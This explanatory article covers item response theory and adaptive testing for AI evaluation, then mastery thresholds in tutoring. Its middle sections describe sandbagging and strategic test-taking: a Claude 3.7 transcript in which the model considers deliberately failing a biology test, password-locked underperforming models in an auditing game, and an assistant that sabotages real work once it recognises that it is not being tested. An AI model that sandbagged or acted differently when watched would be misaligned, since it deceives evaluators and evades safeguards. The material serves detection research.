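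When the method ranked two models with at least 95% confidence, the order was right 99% of the time. But it rated 51% of pairs as tied, although only 26% were tied on the full test. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the method's savings make up for the effort of calibration after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset. A clinic that wants to test one system once would save nothing unless someone else had already calibrated the items.

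### Few models and many items

Exam boards developed these methods for tests with thousands of students and perhaps a hundred items. AI evaluators usually have far more items than models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They used realistic item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks to simulate answers under three versions of item response theory, then tried to recover the original values with four estimation methods, across 18,000 sets of conditions.

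The traditional methods sometimes could not handle large benchmarks. The faster methods could, but their rankings and item estimates were unreliable when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

A question's difficulty can be estimated more precisely when more models have answered it. If a question has a discrimination of 1 and 30 models have answered it, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 0.37, even if the tester knows every model's ability exactly. With 3,467 models, as in the HellaSwag calibration, it can be as low as 0.03. Discrimination is usually harder to estimate than difficulty. Truong and colleagues kept questions that as few as 30 models had answered, and found that adding discrimination and guessing to the Rasch model did not improve its predictions, which they attributed to the limited number of models.

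Clustered abilities cause a different problem. Suppose half the models are weak and half are strong, with none in between. An item that all the strong models pass and all the weak ones fail could have a difficulty anywhere between the two groups' abilities. A new model of middling ability would then get items whose difficulty is largely a guess. Such clusters are likely because language models often come in families with similar training.

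*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to get more information from each model by using the probabilities it gives to answers as well as whether its answer is right. This may help when there are few models, but it can't make up for a gap in the range of their abilities.

Items calibrated on some models may also behave differently with others. Balkır and colleagues tested this by calibrating items on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google and then using them to rank three models from other companies. A fixed set of the most discriminating items ranked the three perfectly on five of nine measures, but on two measures of truthfulness its ranking was closer to the reverse of the correct one. The adaptive test did better on both, with a Kendall's tau of 0.57 and 0.87, but was far from perfect on some other measures. A tester should therefore check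 a bank of calibrated items on new kinds of model before relying on it.

### Uneven skills on one scale

A single ability estimate can hide uneven skills. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can succeed on complex medical questions and still lack basic knowledge needed for safety. An adaptive test could easily miss such gaps. After a few correct answers on drug interactions, the test would stop including simple dose conversions because the ability estimate would imply that the system could do them.

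A good overall fit doesn't rule out such gaps. Truong and colleagues compared a statistical model that used one ability for all 22 datasets with one that used a separate ability for each. The single-ability model gave a correct answer a higher chance of success than a wrong one 83% of the time, compared with 87% for the model with separate abilities. They concluded that a single ability explains performance well. But they found that much of the predictive power came from knowing which questions were hard. A model can predict well on that basis and still miss one system's unusual weakness.

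Testers can check how many abilities the answers reflect, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* does for eight safety benchmarks. They can also use a person-fit statistic to look for improbable patterns of answers, or require a minimum number of items on each topic. For prescriptions, a sensible test would give every system some dose conversions, even though most of those items would add little to the ability estimate.

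### Items that leak

Adaptive tests use their most informative items most often, so those items are the most likely to leak. ATLAS chooses randomly among five items to limit each item's exposure, the share of test takers who see it, but two models taking its HellaSwag test still had about 11% of their items in common. If it had drawn 41 items at random from all 5,600, the overlap would have been less than 1%.

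Balkır and colleagues warn that developers could train their models to answer the items that an adaptive test often selects. A leaked item can still look hard because earlier models failed it, even though a newer model answers it from memory. The newer model's correct answer then raises its ability estimate as if it had solved a hard problem.

Keeping the bank secret helps, as with the medical exam, but a tester who sends questions to a model on its developer's computers reveals them to the developer. Truong and colleagues suggest replacing overused questions with new ones. They trained a language model to write questions of a chosen difficulty and tried it on a safety benchmark. For eight models held out of calibration, ability estimates from the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with estimates from the originals. This is promising, but eight models are too few to establish that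 the new questions measure the same thing, and Truong and colleagues still want human experts to review the questions.

### What the long test measures

Researchers usually judge a short test by how closely it reproduces the result of a long one. If the long test contains wrong answer keys or memorised items, or measures the wrong skill, the short test can reproduce those faults. Balkır and colleagues therefore treat whether a benchmark reflects a real capability as a separate question.

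To check the adaptive test against outside evidence, Zheng and colleagues gave 34 of their models 141 open-ended questions based on health records and clinical scenarios, and had two other language models mark the answers. The scores correlated at about 0.83 with the adaptive test's ability estimates, which makes it less likely that the test only measured skill at multiple choice. But the models ranged from very small ones to some of the best of their time, and almost any two tests of medical knowledge would correlate fairly well across that range. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the test can separate two good systems that a clinic might choose between.

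Neither test involved a model working with patients. Zheng and colleagues recommend the adaptive test for screening models before use and for monitoring later versions, but say it can't replace clinical validation. Short tests may be most useful for monitoring, because developers update their models often. When Truong and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark, the estimated abilities ranged from −0.63 to 0.99. A clinic could repeat a 40-item test after every update and go back to full checking if the estimate fell.

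## Deliberate underperformance on adaptive tests

An adaptive test, like every method so far, depends on the test taker doing its best. A clinic can usually count on this, because a company selling a prescription system wants the system to pass. The incentive reverses when a high score leads to restrictions. AI developers test whether their models could help with dangerous work, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) explains that the results often trigger extra safeguards. A model that failed such a test on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, could be deployed with too few safeguards.

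At least one model has considered underperforming deliberately. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 during a biology test. According to the test's documentation, high performance would prevent the model's deployment. The model planned to give some wrong answers to stay below 50%, then reconsidered and submitted the correct ones.

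### A floor but no ceiling

If a task is too hard to pass by luck and its answer has not leaked, one success shows that the system can do it. A failure shows a limit on the system's ability only if the system was trying. Kovařík and colleagues note that a test can establish a lower bound on the capability of even a fully strategic system, but that sandbagging rules out an upper bound.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of computer system, and starts with even odds that it can. The tester assumes that a skilled model would fail 10% of such tasks by accident, with a 1% chance that it would fail all of them on purpose. A model without the skill always fails. After three failures, the odds that the model has the skill are about 1 to 91. They are about 1 to 100 after 20 failures and still about 1 to 100 after 2,000. An unskilled model and a skilled one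 hiding its skill are equally likely to keep failing, so further failures don't help the tester tell them apart.

To certify that a system is competent, a tester needs enough correct answers on a fair sample of tasks. Failures alone, however many, can't certify that it is incapable. The tester also needs evidence that the system was trying, because a capability is what a system would do if it tried.

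The floor also applies only to what a system can do. Kovařík and colleagues recall Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. The tests correctly showed that the cars could run cleanly, but not that they did so on the road.

### Early errors

Adaptive tests are especially easy to manipulate at the start, because the first answers determine which items come next. In the earlier adaptive test of prescription cases, a system that gets the first three items right has an estimated ability of 1.23. If it gets the first two wrong instead, the estimate falls to −0.91, and the system then needs 15 correct answers in a row to reach 1.23.

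After the two errors, the estimate rises slowly because the computer now chooses easy cases, and a strong system's correct answers to those add little information. The first correct answer raises the estimate by 0.29 and the fifteenth by 0.11. If the test ends before the estimate recovers, the final estimate is too low.

Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, found that early mistakes by able students on adaptive tests could lead to considerable underestimates of their ability, even in tests of 45 items. Lucky early guesses by weak students caused much less bias. This difference makes sense under the usual three-parameter model, which includes a probability that a weak student will guess a hard item correctly but no probability that a strong student will slip on an easy one.

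Rulison and Loken proposed adding an upper limit on the probability of a correct answer, to allow for slips. For example, suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. Without an upper limit or any guessing, a student with an ability of 2 fails it 1.8% of the time and a student with an ability of 3 fails it 0.25% of the time, so an error is about seven times as likely from the weaker student. With an upper limit of 98%, the failure rates are 3.8% and 2.2%. The ratio drops to 1.7, so an error lowers the ability estimate much less. They also recommended a weaker starting assumption about the student's ability, which lets the estimate rise faster after a bad start.

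### Whether adaptivity is to blame

Green replied in 2011 that the effect comes from the scoring, not from adaptive testing, because a test with fixed items produces it too. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and Deng, 2021) supports this with an example of a fixed test that has ten items with difficulties from −4 to 4. Someone who passes the five easiest items and fails the rest gets an ability estimate of 0.06. If they fail the easiest item as well, the estimate drops to −0.76, although a person of average ability would miss that item less than 2% of the time.

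Green also argued that the bias came from selecting unusual cases, because very able students rarely miss items of middling difficulty. This is consistent with the two-parameter model, under which a system with an ability of 2 would miss both opening cases in the prescription example only about once in 8,600 tests. The effect would hardly be noticeable in an average over all the tests that such systems take.

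An upper limit also has drawbacks. When Jian and colleagues allowed for both guesses and slips in the usual way, the estimate for one test taker who had missed the third-easiest item fell from −0.76 to −1.82. They therefore proposed a version that allows for guessing only on items that look far too hard for the test taker. They also report that Barton and Lord, who introduced the four-parameter model in 1981, rescored thousands of students with upper limits of 99% and 98% and found no change large enough to matter. In *Estimation of a four-parameter item response theory model*, Loken and Rulison found that different models gave almost perfectly correlated scores, but the wrong model made the confidence intervals at the extremes less reliable.

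Green's reply is largely convincing for students who are doing their best. It is much weaker for a system that sandbags, because that system can make improbable errors at will. Adaptivity also matters in this case, because a strong system that fails the first few items of an adaptive test may never reach the hard ones. A fixed test still includes them, so the tester can see whether the system passes them.

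### Letting test takers correct mistakes

One remedy for honest slips is to let test takers change their answers at the end. Test designers worried that this would make adaptive tests less precise, since the computer had chosen each item based on the original answers. Lunz, Bergstrom and Wright (1992), in *The Effect of Review on Student Ability and Test Efficiency*, tried it with 220 medical technology students, who on average answered 96 items and changed two. Ability estimates before and after review correlated at 0.98, and the test lost 1% of its efficiency. Three students moved from fail to pass. The largest gain was from 1.00 to 1.73, by a student who changed 14 answers. The students knew the result didn't count, so they may have reviewed less carefully than in a real exam.

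Letting test takers review and change their answers also lets them cheat by failing on purpose to get easy items, then correcting the answers. Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, considered the extreme case of someone who does this on all 30 items of a test. The strategy gains at most 0.2 on the ability scale, and able test takers always lose, because a perfect score on easy items shows only that their ability is above a low level. Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999), in *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, found in simulations and live tests that the strategy sometimes raised estimates and sometimes lowered them, depending partly on the scoring method.

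Better scoring can also reduce the error caused by a bad start. *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses* (Gao, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a method that gives more weight to answers on items that suit the test taker's ability. In the paper's simulations, this made estimates more accurate for people with either unusual or normal answers.

All these remedies help a test taker who wants a high score. A sandbagging system has no reason to correct its errors. If it keeps failing the harder items, the weighting will settle on the level it is faking. The tester needs a way to notice that something is wrong.

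### Improbable patterns of answers

Meijer and van Krimpen-Stoop (2000), in *Detection of person misfit in computerized adaptive tests with polytomous items*, point out that an adaptive test's ability estimate, choice of items and stopping rule all assume that the test taker's answers fit the statistical model. Person-fit statistics check this assumption. They measure how improbable a pattern of answers is, given the ability estimated from it. A common one, written l_z, is:

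l_z = (log-probability of the observed answers − its expected value) / its standard deviation

A strongly negative value means the pattern is much less probable than the model predicts. Suppose a test has ten easy items that a system of the estimated ability passes 90% of the time and ten hard ones that it passes 10% of the time. The first three records below each have ten correct answers, so they lead to the same ability estimate if all items have the same discrimination.

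| Easy items right | Hard items right | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.0 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | −3.0 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | −6.0 |

A system that fails half the easy items and passes half the hard ones may be sandbagging, may have memorised some hard items, or may have uneven skills. It is probably not an ordinary system of middling ability. The statistic can't distinguish between the three explanations, so a tester can use it only as a reason to look more closely.

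An adaptive test removes most of the evidence needed to detect sandbagging. When the test selects items that the system has about an even chance of answering correctly, every sequence of right and wrong answers is about equally probable, so none looks suspicious. A tester who wants to detect sandbagging has to include some items that look much too easy or too hard for the system.

### Person-fit on safety benchmarks

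*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published in August 2026, tested person-fit statistics on language models. Its data are answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. The benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones that look harmful, and tells the truth. A "correct" answer is therefore one that shows safe behaviour, and "ability" means a tendency to behave safely rather than a skill.

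Three factors, which the study calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models on the eight benchmarks, so the benchmarks did not measure a single tendency. Models that scored well on two of the tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a test of answering harmless ones. A model could therefore raise its scores on those two tests by refusing more requests of every kind.

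About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate the scores on three of the benchmarks, with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. Using so few items would cut the cost of running those benchmarks by 97 to 99%. But with 50 items, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

The study's checks for sandbagging used more items than that. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models had to do this on every item, which the study calls uniform sandbagging. Others did it only in the category of harm where they were weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The extra caution raised the models' safety scores, so they were acting more safely than usual under test, like the Volkswagen cars, rather than hiding a skill.

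The researchers calculated l_z from 196 items and flagged values that fell within the lowest tenth of the range seen in 171 ordinary models, which sets the false-alarm rate at 10%. As a second check, they re-estimated the model's ability from 40 items and compared the result with an estimate from an earlier test.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| In its weakest category only | 90% |
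| When a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every item | 35% |

Person-fit missed most of the uniform cases because a model that is more cautious on every item looks like a very cautious ordinary model. The comparison with past ability caught 84% of these. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each kind of case.

These rates come from only 30 or 31 runs of each kind, so the 90% could plausibly be from 74 to 98%. If one model in 100 sandbags selectively, and person-fit catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of honest models, it will flag 9 sandbagging models and 99 honest ones in every 1,000. Only one flagged model in 12 would be sandbagging. Running both checks can only add to the false alarms. The comparison with past ability also requires an honest earlier result, since a model that sandbagged the same way in both tests would show no change.

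The study used the two-parameter model throughout. Adding a guess probability improved the fit on one benchmark by one of two standard criteria, and adding a slip probability never improved it. The study included far too few language models to estimate so many extra quantities reliably, so this result isn't good evidence that language models never slip. A tester who wants Rulison and Loken's upper limit may have to choose its value by judgment.

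The largest limitation is that the researchers prompted the models to sandbag. They warn that models trained to sandbag might be harder to catch, and note that they did not test any model trained to evade these checks. Their results also don't show how well person-fit would detect a model that hides a skill, since all their benchmarks measured behaviour.

### Checks for swapped models

The same methods can help a clinic notice that a developer has replaced a model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compared 134 models in pairs and found that a 40-item ability test could distinguish 99.5% of the pairs on at least one benchmark. The test could not separate the other 41 pairs, but the models in those pairs still gave different results on a median of 1,052 individual items.

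The researchers then tried to identify models from their answers alone. They collected answers again from 16 services, using 500 chosen items for each, and matched them to earlier records. The matching correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and did not distinguish between two services that seemed to run the same model under different names.

To use this method, a tester first has to measure how often a service disagrees with itself. Repeated answers typically received different marks on 2.8% of items on one benchmark, but on 25% of items on TruthfulQA, where the marking method was sensitive to small changes in wording. One service's TruthfulQA results differed from its results two months earlier on 33.6% of items. The researchers concluded that its behaviour had changed, because they expected chance to account for only 2% in that case. This evidence looks weaker when compared with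 the typical figure of 25%. A clinic should run the comparison several times before accusing a supplier of switching models.

### Scoring below chance

A sandbagging test taker can give itself away by getting too many answers wrong. Someone who knows nothing will get about half of the questions right on a two-choice test. To do much worse, they have to recognise the right answers and avoid them.

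Forensic psychologists use below-chance scores to detect people who pretend to have lost their memory or senses. The Test of Memory Malingering, which *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes, shows people 50 drawings and then asks them to pick each one out from a pair. Someone who guessed throughout would get 12 or fewer right about once in 6,500 tests. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, explain that testers should use the binomial distribution to calculate which scores guessing could plausibly produce, because guessers don't all score exactly 50%. With 50 two-choice items, 18 is the highest cutoff that keeps a guesser's chance of scoring at or below it under 5%.

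*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed the suspect two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Guessing would produce ten wrong choices in a row only about 0.1% of the time, so the suspect must have been able to tell which set was worth more.

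A score near 50% is harder to interpret. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that a substantial share of people who fake an impairment deliberately answer at random, so the test misses them. The memory test therefore has a second threshold. The test looks hard but is so easy that people with real memory problems usually do well, so examiners become suspicious at scores of 45 or below. Setting this threshold requires knowing how people with a real impairment perform, and a tester may not have the equivalent information for a new AI system.

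So far, the method has not worked on language models. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested small models instructed to underperform on multiple-choice questions. The models tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid correct answers. According to a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), none of the 12 combinations in the original experiment scored significantly below chance. Larger models may behave differently.

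The format of the test also limits the method. With four options, a guesser gets about 12 of 50 right, and a tester needs to see 7 or fewer before becoming suspicious. With open questions, a guesser gets almost nothing right, so there is no room to score below chance. Many tests of dangerous capabilities use open questions, so a low score on them could come from either an incapable model or a sandbagging one.

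### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a contest to test whether experts could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five language models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The organisers could use the password to confirm which models were sandbagging. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. The other three models performed normally but had odd habits that might attract suspicion, such as using too many double negatives.

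A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and flagging all three honest ones as sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then classified two of the five correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

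Reading the answers failed to identify the sandbagging models because their work closely resembled that of a weaker model. Probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better. They correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but unusual behavior in the honest models also caused false alarms.

Asking the models directly didn't help. *Did you lie?* (2026) shows that a confession can be false. Its researchers asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, the model on which Taylor and colleagues based theirs, falsely answered yes to three, and a smaller Llama model did so to six. Three other models made no false confessions.

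Training was by far the most effective method. After training on a single correct example from the same test, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Training on examples from other tests was unreliable, because a model might sandbag on only some tests. A large improvement after so little training suggests the model already had the skill. But some honest models improved too, perhaps because they learned from the example what kind of answer was expected, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

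A tester who wants to certify that a model can't do something doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging, only what it can do after a serious attempt to bring out its best performance. If the model still fails after training on correct examples, that failure is much better evidence of a limit on its ability than its original score. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that such training may be infeasible for open-ended tasks, where nobody can easily show the model a perfect answer, and that outside testers often lack permission to train a model.

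The contest had only one team of detectives and ten models, including five from an easier practice round, so it can't give reliable detection rates. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with passwords may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag to pursue their own goals. But a model that has to reason about when to sandbag might reveal its plan in writing, as Claude 3.7 did.

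### Strategic test takers

A strategic system could also give a long run of correct answers and then behave differently in use. Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to analyse this. In their example, a company tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and, if it finds no deliberate security flaw, uses the assistant for 10,000 more. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would rather write insecure code.

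If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1% of tasks at random, it would almost certainly be caught. After 1,000 clean results, the odds that the assistant is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. But if it can recognise a test, it will behave perfectly during the test and sabotage the real work, so the 1,000 clean results would not be evidence about whether it is misaligned.

In a third case, the assistant is strategic but can't tell tests from real work, so it has to choose one rate of sabotage for both. If it gains only from sabotage, its best choice is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing the test, and if it passes, it will introduce about ten flaws in the 10,000 real tasks. That is within the zero-failure bound, which allows up to about 30 errors in 10,000 tasks after 1,000 correct answers. The bound can therefore hold for a strategic system too, as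 long as the system can't tell tests from real work.

Partial recognition can be nearly as bad as full recognition. If some real tasks contain a detail that never appears in a test, the assistant can behave perfectly until it sees that detail. Kovařík and colleagues show that this can be its best strategy, in which case adding more tests makes no difference.

Kovařík and colleagues present these as simple models. Some researchers doubt the problem will be so severe, because companies may always be able to make realistic tests, or may learn to detect deception by examining a model's internal activity. Kovařík and colleagues reply that both hopes are speculative, and that a sufficiently capable system might learn to mislead internal checks as well.

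Tests drawn from real use, such as the monthly reviews planned for Doctronic in Utah, avoid part of the problem. If physicians pick cases at random after the system has decided them, nothing in a request can reveal whether anyone will check it. If the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets 1% wrong, by accident or on purpose, reviewing 5% of the renewals gives physicians a 39% chance of seeing at least one error in a month and a 99.8% chance over a year. These figures assume that physicians recognise any error they see.

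## Whether mastery thresholds predict students' later performance

Education researchers can check whether a mastery threshold predicts later performance, because students who pass it go on to answer more questions. Physicians can similarly review a sample of an AI system's decisions each month to find out whether their early trust in it was justified.

*Defining Mastery* (Kelly, Wang and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes three outcomes that a threshold might predict: whether the student gets the next similar question right; whether the student can answer a transfer question, which needs the same skill in a different form; and how the student does on a test days or weeks later. A threshold could predict the first outcome well and the other two badly, since a student who has just repeated a procedure three times can probably repeat it again but may not understand it or remember it next month.

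### Three or five in a row

Kelly and colleagues used data from the homework platform ASSISTments to study 285 students who got three answers right in a row without making an error. Of these, 80% got the next two questions right, 18% missed one and 2% missed both.

These students missed about 11% of the two further questions. If each student had slipped at random at that rate, 79% would have got both questions right and 1% would have missed both, which is close to what happened. If many of them had been lucky guessers, more would have missed both. Three correct answers in a row therefore predicted success on the next similar question well.

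Bayesian knowledge tracing added little predictive value. Most students were above its 0.95 threshold, and 91% of them got the next question right, compared with 84% of the 32 students below it. Most of those 32 would have gained little from more practice.

To study transfer, Kelly and colleagues ran a randomised experiment that compared different thresholds.

| Rule | Students | Met the rule | Met the rule and passed the transfer question | Missed the rule but passed the transfer question |
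|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a row | 37 | 33 | 17 of 33 (52%) | 0 of 4 |
| Five in a row | 37 | 23 | 16 of 23 (70%) | 3 of 14 |

Of the 33 students who answered three questions in a row correctly, 16 failed the transfer question, compared with 7 of the 23 who answered five in a row correctly. Bayesian knowledge tracing did no better than requiring three in a row, since 29 of the 60 students above its threshold failed. Kelly and colleagues concluded that three correct answers in a row are enough to predict performance on the next question, but that five are better for predicting transfer.

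The second conclusion rests on only 56 students who met one rule or the other. With so few, the true difference between the two pass rates could be anywhere from zero to more than 40 percentage points. Each student's transfer score also came from a single question, so one slip looked the same as a failure to transfer.

### Selection and practice

Even if the difference is real, the extra questions may not have taught students anything. A stricter rule can improve the results of those who pass either because the extra practice makes students better or because the rule holds back more of the weak ones, which is a selection effect.

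Suppose that practice teaches nothing and that 50 of 100 students have the skill. Students with the skill pass the transfer question 80% of the time, and the others pass it 20% of the time. If all 50 skilled students and 40 unskilled ones meet a loose rule, 48 of those 90, or 53%, also pass the transfer question. If the 50 skilled students and only 10 unskilled ones meet a strict rule, 42 of those 60, or 70%, pass it. These percentages are almost the same as in the experiment, although no student in the example has learned anything.

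Counting everyone in each group, including students who never met the rule, removes the selection effect. In the experiment, 17 of the 37 students under the rule of three passed the transfer question, as did 19 of the 37 under the rule of five. A difference of two students is too small to show whether the extra practice helped.

Selection is useful to a doctor deciding whether to trust an AI system, because it keeps out systems that lack the skill, though it is a problem for a teacher who hopes that a higher threshold will make pupils learn more. A frozen system does not learn from answering questions, so selection is the only benefit of requiring a longer run of correct answers. But the rule selects for whatever the test questions measure, and many students who answered five in a row correctly still could not do the transfer question.

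There is some evidence that stricter criteria help people with material they were not taught directly. For example, a child who has learned to name a picture in Spanish may also be able to pick out the picture on hearing the Spanish word. This is a narrow form of transfer, since only the direction of the question changes. *A Systematic Review of Emergent Learning Outcomes*, which covers the teaching of foreign words, describes an experiment by Fienup and Brodsky in which stricter training criteria led to more correct answers on untaught material. In the review's own analysis, the two studies with the lowest criteria also had the lowest average scores on later tests.

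### A randomised experiment with 800,000 students

Much better evidence about retention comes from the tutoring system ALEKS. A stricter rule requires five points to finish a topic, and a looser one requires three. A correct answer that follows another correct answer earns two points, so three correct answers in a row are enough under the stricter rule and two under the looser one.

Ordinary ALEKS data give a misleading comparison of the rules because ALEKS applies the looser rule to topics that, by its estimate, the student may already know. This, rather than any benefit of less practice, is why students remembered topics better when they had learned them under the looser rule.

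Matayoshi and colleagues, who work for the company that makes ALEKS, solved this problem with an experiment. From April 2023 to November 2024, the software picked a rule at random for one in ten topics that students started. They measured retention with an extra question that ALEKS adds to its regular progress tests. The question covers a randomly chosen topic that the student has already mastered, and the answer doesn't affect the test result. This gave them about 1.4 million retention checks on 806,279 students.

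Students took an average of 7.4 actions (answers or looks at a worked solution) to master a topic under the stricter rule, compared with 5.4 under the looser one. In the later checks, students answered about 63% of questions correctly on topics mastered under the stricter rule and 61% on topics mastered under the looser one. After adjusting for differences such as students' initial knowledge, Matayoshi and colleagues estimated the gain from the stricter rule separately for each week since learning. Most estimates were below two percentage points, and they tended to shrink over time.

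Students gained more from the stricter rule on topics where their first answer was wrong. The estimated gain on those topics peaked at over four points and later declined, while it was always under two points when the first answer was right. Gains were also larger for topics that students tended to forget.

A student's first answer on a topic predicted retention much better than the mastery rule did. Under the looser rule, students later answered 67% of questions correctly on topics where their first answer was right, and 55% on topics where it was wrong. A tester who looks only at the final streak misses this information.

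### How much selection could explain

The experiment assigned the rules at random, but the retention checks covered only topics students had already mastered. Students mastered 80.9% of the topics they began under the looser rule and 78.9% under the stricter one. Matayoshi and colleagues acknowledge that students who succeed under the stricter rule therefore tend to be slightly stronger or to understand the topic better. They did not try to separate this selection effect from the effect of practice, because designers of tutoring software mainly care about the combined result.

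The selection effect could account for at most roughly three quarters of the two-point difference in retention. About 2.5% of the topics that students mastered under the looser rule would not have counted as mastered under the stricter one. If students later got every question on those topics wrong, leaving them out would raise the looser rule's retention rate from 61.3% to 62.8%. If students got 40% of those questions right, which is more realistic, selection would account for only about a quarter of the difference.

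Practice probably helped, but not by much. Students forgot or slipped on nearly 40% of the topics they had mastered, whichever mastery rule they had met.

### Mastery and the next lesson

A high threshold could also be worthwhile if knowing one topic well makes the next one easier to learn. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues studied this in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (2025), using data covering 543 students and 5,039 lessons from Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in seven African countries use through WhatsApp. Each short lesson ends with ten questions.

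Zhang and colleagues used Bayesian knowledge tracing to estimate each student's probability of mastery at the end of a lesson, then compared it with the student's score on the next lesson in the same topic. Students who ended at 0.98 or higher answered 83% of the next lesson's questions correctly, while those who ended between 0.95 and 0.98 answered 69% correctly. This looks like a strong argument for raising the usual threshold from 0.95 to 0.98.

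But when the researchers adjusted for student ability and problem difficulty, the difference fell from 14 points to about four, so these two factors accounted for most of it. A student who does well in one lesson tends to do well in the next, whether or not the first lesson helped with the second.

Even the remaining four points may not be an effect of greater mastery. A student who is rested and paying attention will do better than usual in two lessons on the same evening, and adjusting for the student's average level can't remove that effect. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not prove causation.

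Extra practice required by a threshold could not have caused the difference either, because Rori had no mastery rule. Students worked through about ten questions per lesson regardless of how well they did, so those who ended above 0.98 had generally given better answers to about the same number of questions.

The study is also a poor test of 0.98 as a threshold. With a guess probability of 0.2 and a slip probability of 0.1, one correct answer is more than enough to raise the probability of mastery from 0.95 to 0.98. The top group included everyone from 0.98 up to near certainty, and it was 18 times as large as the group just below it. Its average of 83% probably reflects students who had answered nearly everything correctly, and is little evidence of how students who had only just reached 0.98 would perform. To learn whether 0.98 is a good place to stop, researchers would have to compare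 students just above and just below it, or assign the threshold at random.

Performance on the next lesson also showed no visible jump at the usual threshold of 0.95. After the adjustment, students between 0.95 and 0.98 did slightly worse than those between 0.90 and 0.95, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Stricter criteria in one-to-one teaching

Higher criteria made a much larger difference in experiments with children who have autism or intellectual disabilities. Behaviour analysts often teach these children one to one, in short sessions of repeated questions, and need a rule for when to move on. Pitts and Hoerger note in *Mastery Criteria and the Maintenance of Skills in Children with Developmental Disabilities* that practitioners often choose this rule arbitrarily. Richling, Williams and Carr (2019) surveyed practitioners for *The effects of different mastery criteria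 on the skill maintenance of children* and found that the most common rule was 80% correct in three sessions in a row.

*A Comparison of the Effects of Differing Mastery Criteria on Maintenance* (Richling, 2017), the dissertation behind that work, tested the rule with eight children aged four to nine. Each child learned three sets of pictures. Richling taught one set until the child scored at least 60% in three sessions in a row, another to 80% and the third to 100%, assigning the criteria to the sets at random. Richling then tested the children once a week for four weeks, without praising correct answers or helping with wrong ones. Four of the children did this for two different tasks, which made 12 comparisons in total.

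After training to 100%, no child scored below 80% a week later, and in 11 of the 12 cases the child still scored at least 70% after four weeks. Training to 80% was much less effective, with scores of 50% or lower after one week in seven of the 12 cases. That count comes from the child-by-child results; the figure in Richling's summary is eight. The 80% rule is the most common in practice, but it was hardly better than the 60% rule and clearly beat it in only three cases.

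Selection can't explain these results, because every child reached all three criteria and Richling compared each child's results only with that child's own. The extra training must have helped, unless the sets differed in difficulty. That is possible with only eight children, but the difference would have to run in the same direction for most of them.

One likely reason the effect was so much larger than in ALEKS is that the criteria were much further apart. Each session had ten questions, so the 100% rule required 30 correct answers in a row, while the 80% rule allowed six errors in 30. In ALEKS, a student can meet the stricter rule with one more correct answer than the looser rule requires. The children also had to remember arbitrary names for pictures, whereas a student who forgets a step in algebra can sometimes work it out again.

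A child could also meet the lowest criterion by luck on one of the tasks. Four of the children had to choose between two cards, and a child who pointed at random would score 60% or more in three given sessions about 5% of the time. Some children who seemed to forget a skill may therefore never have learned it.

Later work suggests that the criterion doesn't have to be 100%. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* summarises a replication in which children kept their skills for up to a month after training to 90% or 100%, but not after training to 80%. Earlier research had found that 90% was not always enough. The replication used a different teaching method, which began with full help and gradually withdrew it, so the right threshold may depend on how children are taught.

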